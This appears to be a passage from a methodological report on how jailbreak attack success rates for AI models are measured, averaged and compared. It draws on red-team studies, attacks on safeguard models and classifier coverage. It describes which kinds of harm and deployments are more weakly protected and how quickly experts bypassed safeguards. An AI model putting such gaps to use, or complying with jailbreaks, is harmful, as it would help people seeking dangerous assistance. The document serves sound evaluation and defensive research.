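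Tools for repeated testing are becoming available. NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench on the day that Artificial Analysis launched its index. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控：英伟达推出Model Risk Bench模型风险评估套件* (2026), a Chinese news report, developers can use the toolkit to find a model's weaknesses, train the model further against them and test it again. They would do well to test after each change instead of once at the end. The toolkit also draws on content-safety models from Cisco.

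### One result for each deployment

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations. They include shared benchmarks, with results reported for each kind of biological risk alongside false refusals. Developers would also report how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass. The recommendation most relevant to comparisons is that developers assess safeguards for each major deployment, not once per model, because different customers can get the same model with different protection.

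Applied to the two hypothetical models, this would replace one rate per model with a list like this one:

| Deployment | ASR |
|---|---|
| A, downloaded weights | 20% |
| A, hosted behind the filter | 2% |
| B, public service | 4% |
| B, vetted customers with the filter off | 40% |

Readers can no longer tell from the list whether A or B is safer overall, but they can find the deployment that concerns them. The highest rate belongs to B, in a version that most attackers can't reach. How much this matters depends on how well the developer vets its customers and protects their accounts. GovAI therefore recommends extra oversight of such access when a developer relaxes a model's restrictions.

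This kind of reporting is difficult for open-weight models, because a developer can't test every host's filters. The developer could publish the result for the model alone and leave hosts to report their own results. GovAI also acknowledges that current evaluations focus mostly on model-level safeguards. They cover access controls and monitoring after release much less, though these measures may stop an attacker who has already found a working jailbreak. GovAI's report outlines preliminary combined "safeguard levels" that would include these measures too.

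Test reports should also identify the version tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. Anthropic then compared outside testers' initial findings with its own results for the snapshots and the final version. Testing a snapshot gives outsiders time to find problems that the developer can fix, but an attack success rate measured on it may not apply to the released system. Some current reports are quite detailed about what they tested. For example, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives separate results for the runs that an older model handled.

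### When the filter changes but the model stays the same

A provider can update its filter at any time without retraining the model or changing its name. If B's provider improved its filter to stop 97% of successful attacks instead of 90%, B's ASR would fall from 4% to 1.2%. B would then look safer than A, which has an ASR of 2% behind the old filter, although neither model had changed. If the provider instead loosened the filter to stop only 80% because customers complained about false refusals, B's ASR would double from 4% to 8%.

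Differences between customers can be even larger. In areas such as cybersecurity, an ASR measured on Anthropic's Fable doesn't apply to Mythos, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. An average over all customers can hide such an exception almost completely. If 2% of the attacks on B came from approved accounts with no filter, B's overall ASR would be 4.7%, compared with 4% for the public and 40% for those accounts.

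In SecureBio's tests in autumn 2026, one Anthropic model suddenly answered more harmless biology prompts. The cause could have been a looser filter or an unannounced change to the model. Distinguishing the two would require information from inside the company, such as a log showing whether the filter or the model refused each request.

Outside testers can at least detect that something has changed by repeating the same test on a schedule. The sample-size formula for comparing two rates gives about 500 independent prompts per test for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success rate from 4% to 1.2%, and about 550 for a rise from 4% to 8%. Monthly testing is affordable with a fixed list of prompts, but much less so with skilled human attackers.

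A downloaded model does not change in this way, so a tester who uses the same weights, settings and prompts should get roughly the same ASR a year later. This makes open-weight models without added safeguards a useful baseline for repeated tests. Attackers will have found new jailbreaks by then, though, so a test that includes them will probably give a higher rate.

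## What a breakdown by category shows and hides

Most attack success rates combine several kinds of harm, so two systems with similar rates can fail on different kinds. The table shows results for two hypothetical systems, E and F, on a test with 900 prompts about fraud and 100 about weapons.

| | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (900 prompts) | 1% | 8% |
| Weapons (100 prompts) | 60% | 8% |
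| Average over prompts | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Average over categories | 30.5% | 8.0% |
| Worst category | 60% | 8% |

E has the lower rate over all 1,000 prompts because nine tenths of them are about fraud, where it rarely fails. But someone who tries to get help with a weapon from E will succeed more often than not, which the overall rate of 6.9% doesn't show.

### Three summaries of the same results

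Both averages in the table are weighted sums of the category rates:

$$\text{ASR} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\text{ASR}_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

Averaging over prompts sets the weight $w_k$ to category $k$'s share of the test's prompts. Averaging over categories gives each of the $K$ categories a weight of $1/K$. E leads only while the weapons category has less than about 12% of the weight. It has 10% in this test, so another 22 weapons prompts of the same kind would put F first without any change to either system.

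If a test contains each harm in the proportion in which real attackers seek it, the average over prompts predicts how often they would succeed. Test authors rarely know those proportions, and averaging over categories just assumes they are equal. The rate for the worst category is the relevant figure for an operator that has to keep every harm below some limit, or for an attacker who will accept any harm. For an attacker with one particular aim, the relevant figure is the rate for the category that includes it.

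Weighting categories equally also makes the average noisier, because a small category then counts as much as a large one. For E, the standard error is 0.6 points if we average over prompts and 2.5 points if we average over categories.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which measured one attack on seven open-weights models, shows a milder version of E's pattern. Erotic content was the largest category in its test set but among the categories where the attack succeeded least often, so an average over prompts makes the models look more robust than they are against, for example, requests about digital crime.

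Combining whole test sets raises the same problem on a larger scale. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) used five existing test sets to compare 24 models on violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The smallest set had 100 prompts, and the largest, a multiple-choice test of social bias called BBQ, had 58,492 questions. If all the items had been pooled, BBQ and a collection of 38,961 red-teaming attacks would together have had 99% of the weight, and the smallest set 0.1%.

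Weighting the five sets equally is more sensible, but it still gives the six risks unequal weight, because four of the sets cover violence and only two cover sexual content. The sets also measure different things. BBQ measures the accuracy of answers, and another set, XSTest, measures how models handle both harmless and harmful prompts. An average over all five is therefore not an attack success rate, though it may still be a useful summary.

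The choice of average can matter even when nobody has made it deliberately. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 safeguard models on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, such as finance, education and cybersecurity. They then attacked the five strongest. These are the results for two of them, LLM Guard (GPT-4o acting as a safeguard) and NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive:

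| | LLM Guard | Aegis Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 11 test sets | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| Average over 8 domains | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| Code generation | 99.0% | 43.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 36.8% | 76.8% |
| Worst test set | 99.1% | 89.2% |

Kang and colleagues published an average over 11 test sets. Social media counts three times in that average and general regulation twice, because those domains have three and two test sets. LLM Guard leads Aegis by 3 points on the average. The lead shrinks to half a point if each domain counts once, and Aegis is ahead on the worst test set. None of these summaries would help someone building a coding assistant, who needs to know that Aegis is clearly better at blocking misuse of code generation.

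Kang and colleagues used only examples that all five safeguard models had flagged before the attack, and counted an attack as successful when the altered example passed as safe. Their success rates therefore leave out harmful content that a safeguard model misses without any attack, and they don't show whether a generative model would have complied.

### When the order changes between categories

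If one of two systems has the lower attack success rate in every category, it ranks first under any set of weights applied to both. The choice of weights can change the order only when each system has the lower rate in at least one category.

A breakdown by category sometimes leaves the ranking of models unchanged. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, sorted its attacks into five groups. Attacks that chain several tools together were the most successful against every model, with rates of 28% for GPT-4o, 48% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66% for Mistral Large 3. Models that resisted attacks well overall generally did so in every group. The groups were methods of attack, so this doesn't show that the ranking would also hold across kinds of harm.

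*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares models across ten categories of harm, using the same subset of attacks for each, and concludes that no model dominates the others. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, this conclusion depends on a very small difference. Fable 5 had the lower attack success rate in nine categories, and in the tenth, child safety, its rate was 5.15%, compared with 5.02% for Fable 5.1. Detecting a gap that small with the usual 80% power would take about 450,000 independent prompts per model, so Fable 5 may well be at least as robust as Fable 5.1 in all ten.

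There is better evidence that the order of Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 depends on the category. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 9.24% of the time on cybersecurity and 10.78% on child safety, compared with 1.17% and 5.02% for Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 had the highest attack success rate of the three models in seven other categories, including 13.52% on criminal and economic harm. A bank concerned about economic harm and a software company concerned about cybersecurity could therefore reasonably prefer different models.

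The three models had clearly different attack success rates when the attacker used persuasion, but similar rates under an adaptive search. For the same models, a category table made with only one of these attacks could therefore look very different from a table made with the other.

### Simpson's paradox

A system can even have the lower rate in every category and the higher rate overall. System H is safer than System G on both easy and hard attacks in this example, but looks less than half as safe in total:

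| | System G | System H |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 2% | 1% |
| Hard prompts | 30% | 20% |
| Share of prompts that were hard | 20% | 80% |
| Overall | 7.6% | 16.2% |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because hard prompts, meaning those that are hard for the system to withstand, make up four times as large a share of H's test as of G's. If both systems faced equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, G's rate would be 16% and H's 10.5%. A tester who has the category rates can make this correction without rerunning the tests.

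Few testers would choose such different mixes on purpose, but missing runs can also make the mixes differ. Suppose both systems get 1,000 easy prompts and 1,000 hard ones, and 750 of G's hard runs time out. If the tester leaves those runs out, G has 95 successes in 1,250 runs, or 7.6%. H has no missing runs and 210 successes in 2,000, or 10.5%. G ranks first, even though H is safer in both categories.

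The right correction depends on why the runs are missing. If they timed out for reasons unrelated to safety, the tester should repeat them or give both systems the same mix of categories. If G's filter blocked them, they count as failed attacks on the system, so G's rate is 95 out of 2,000, or 4.75%, and G is safer than H as a product. The tester could reasonably leave out the blocked runs only in a test of the bare model, and would still have to compare the two models category by category.

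Contests with human attackers can also produce unequal mixes if participants drift towards the goals that seem easiest against each model. Incomplete testing can have the same effect. In December 2026, Gray Swan had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so averaging each model's results would compare the models on different sets of tests. Gray Swan instead sorts its tests into nine risk areas, four of them catastrophic, and reports each test separately.

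### Why protection is uneven

Developers build safeguards against the harms that worry them most. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) described one model that the institute's team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributed the difference to companies deliberately investing in safeguards against a few kinds of misuse, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations.

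Davies pointed out that this explains some of the contradictory claims about how easy models are to break. A developer can correctly report that a new model resists attacks, and people on social media can post real toxic output from it a few hours later, because they have tested different categories.

Progress can be just as uneven across categories. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about forty times as long to find a biological misuse jailbreak in the later one. They broke the earlier model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours. The result applies only to biological misuse, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

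In July 2026 Anthropic listed what Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block. The list includes clearly dangerous work, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do. The classifiers also block a large fraction of lower-risk requests as a safety margin. They don't cover fraud without malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets or automated purchasing, although other classifiers cover some of these. In the red-team study, Fable 5.1 had a low attack success rate on cybersecurity and a much higher one on criminal and economic harm. Targeting like this could explain the difference, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

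The 19 safeguard models that Kang and colleagues tested were uneven too. They measured performance mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged content that is really unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe content that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

On examples based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples but less than 4% of those based on the EU AI Act. A service that relied on Llama Guard 4 could have a low attack success rate on a cybersecurity test but almost no protection against uses such as manipulative advertising.

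Newer versions of Llama Guard detected a wider range of harmful content but did not improve in every category. From the first version to the fourth, the average F1 on the Instagram examples rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. The score for hate speech, however, fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth, a decline that the average alone does not show.

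The safeguard models resisted attacks better on practices that the EU AI Act bans than on those it regulates less strictly. WildGuard, the most robust of the five, had an attack success rate near zero on the banned practices. Kang and colleagues suggest that the banned practices are easier to recognise, and that developers train less against the others. Both seem plausible, but the results can't distinguish between them. If generative models follow the same pattern, an average over all categories will overstate how often attackers get help with the most serious practices.

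A category breakdown measured on plain requests can change greatly under attack. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the share of unsafe responses to plain requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under jailbreaks, the rates for all hazards fell between 14.78% and 22.66%, so the rate for violent crimes rose at least ninefold. Refusal training had made the systems much better at declining plain requests about violence than about sex, but the jailbreaks removed most of that difference.

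A category can also look safe only because one safeguard blocks requests that the model itself would answer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model, one with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, while versions with the full safeguards refused every time. A breakdown of the full system alone would not have shown this weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of the requests even without the classifiers.

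### Small categories and the worst of many

Dividing a test into categories leaves fewer prompts in each. If a system fails on none of ten prompts, the 95% interval for its true rate extends to 31%:

$$1 - 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.31.$$

Bringing this limit down to 5% takes 72 prompts without a successful attack. A test with 16 categories would then need 1,152 prompts, far more than most of the public test sets have.

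*AMT-X* (2026) attacked six models with one goal per category. It succeeded against all six in every category except indiscriminate weapons, where it failed against GPT-5.2. The success rate was therefore 83.3% for that category and 100% for the others. A difference of one failed attack is too little evidence that models resist requests about weapons better, and the paper itself warns that a single goal can't show how vulnerable a category is.

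Repeated attempts can make a category's percentages look precise even when it contains few prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, OpenAI's gpt-oss had a lower attack success rate than a Llama model on crimes and illegal activities, at 0.9% against 9.3%. On physical harm the order was reversed, with 1.8% for gpt-oss and 0.4% for Llama. The crimes category contains 188 original prompts, but physical harm contains only six. One attempt on each of six prompts couldn't produce a rate of 0.4%, so these rates must come from many attempts on each original prompt. Those attempts provide almost no evidence about other requests involving physical harm.

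Looking for the worst category creates another problem. Suppose a system has a true rate of 20% in all 16 categories of a test, with ten prompts in each, the same layout as Chu and colleagues' prompt set. In a single category, the chance of four or more successes is 12%. The chance that at least one of the 16 categories shows a rate of 40% or more is

$$1 - (1-0.12)^{16} \approx 0.87.$$

On average, the worst category would show a rate of 44%, more than twice the true rate. There is an 84% chance that at least one category would show no successes. A report on this system could easily describe a serious weakness in one area and excellent protection in another, when neither exists.

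The error shrinks with more prompts per category. With 100 prompts in each, the worst of the 16 would show about 27% on average. The error also grows with the number of categories, so a system tested on 16 will tend to have a higher worst rate than an equally safe one tested on five. The simplest remedy is to retest the category that looks worst with new prompts. If its rate was high by chance, it will usually fall towards the average.

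The same caution applies to surprising changes within a category. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sexual content was the only hazard for which jailbreaks lowered the share of unsafe responses, from 20.31% to 17.67%. This 2.6-point fall could easily be chance. The published percentages fit 192 responses to plain prompts per hazard, or 24 prompts sent to eight systems, which gives the plain rate alone a margin of error of nearly 6 points. Another possible explanation is that systems might recognise a jailbreak and refuse something they would have answered if asked plainly.

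### Borders between categories

Many requests fit more than one category. A phishing email might count as fraud or as cybercrime. Anthropic's classifiers cover emails that deliver malware but not scams that only persuade someone to send money.

Some requests fit more than one category, and where the tester puts them can change the results considerably. Suppose a system fails on 4 of 40 ordinary fraud prompts, 12 of 40 ordinary cybercrime prompts and 8 of 10 phishing prompts. Counting phishing as fraud gives failure rates of 24% for fraud and 30% for cybercrime. Counting it as cybercrime gives 10% and 40%, which makes fraud look like a minor problem and cybercrime look much worse. The overall rate is 27% either way. A separate phishing category would show that the system is weakest there, with an 80% failure rate, though that figure would rest on only ten prompts.

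Two tests may use the same category name for different things. Kang and colleagues give the example of privacy violations, which mean something different on social media than in a personnel department. If one system's "privacy" rate came from the first setting and another's from the second, the two rates would measure attack success for different kinds of violation.

### Categories that nobody tested

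Leaving a category out of an average amounts to assuming that its rate equals the average of the others. Suppose a system averages 5% over nine equally weighted categories, and nobody has tested the tenth. The average over all ten could be anything from 4.5% to 14.5%.

Gaps like this have been common. Of the 24 models Kaiyom and colleagues tested, 13 had no earlier published result on any of the five test sets, either from developers or from the sets' authors. They also cite a survey that found 102 safety test sets published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Running all five sets on every model filled the gaps for the six risks, but not for other harms.

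MLCommons left out one category of attacks, "content framing and deception", because its automated judge couldn't evaluate the results reliably. It did so for every system, so the comparison remains fair for the other attacks. But a system especially vulnerable to deceptive framing would look safer than it is.

Some gaps come from the rules a test is based on. Poly-Guard's categories are drawn from more than 150 policy documents, most of them from Western institutions and global platforms. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that harms specific to other regions are missing, so someone deploying a safeguard model in, say, India or Nigeria would have to test for those separately.

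### Counting serious harms for more

A plain average counts instructions for a weapon and a rude joke as one success each. Suppose that 100 attacks on system A produce ten successes, all rude jokes, and the same attacks on system B produce five, all weapons instructions. B has half the ASR of A. If a weapons success counts $w$ times as much as a rude joke, A scores 10 and B scores $5w$, so A is safer whenever $w$ is more than 2. Hardly anyone would set $w$ as low as 2, so people can agree on the ranking without agreeing on an exact weight.

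Testers can also grade the prompts in advance. SecureBio sorts the prompts in its BioTIER test into three tiers. The highest covers narrow topics that SecureBio thinks models should restrict for everyone, the middle covers risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the lowest covers biology that should be open to all. A refusal rate for each tier is more useful than one rate for "biology", because a refusal is correct in the highest tier and a mistake in the lowest.

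Another approach is to grade the jailbreak instead of the prompt. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, to rate jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how wide their scope is and how easy they are to deploy. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, which security teams use to score the severity of software flaws.

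Anthropic had published a draft with similar criteria in July, limited to cybersecurity and developed with industry partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different attack tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
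- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The sum determines a provisional level from 0 to 4. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always at level 0, however easy it is to use, but its successes would still count in full toward an attack success rate.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find this flaw just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity weights therefore go out of date as public tools improve, even if the system and the prompts stay the same.

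Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so averaging the levels would be a mistake. If "several" means five, one jailbreak at level 4 is as serious as 125 at level 1. A system with one jailbreak at level 1 and one at level 3 has the same average level as a system with two at level 2, but its total severity is 2.6 times as high. Adding the scores for the four criteria is reasonable, however, because the scale is logarithmic and adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that gives twice as much capability as another, but to half as many attackers, might do about the same total harm.

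A severity level describes one jailbreak, while an ASR describes how often attacks on a list of prompts succeed, so neither can replace the other. Two systems might each have a 5% ASR on cybersecurity, but the successful attacks on the first use a public jailbreak that anyone can copy, while those on the second use a technique that took specialists months to develop. If the jailbreaks give attackers similar capabilities, the first system is the more urgent problem. Testers could show this difference by listing the level of the most severe jailbreak they found next to the ASR for each category.
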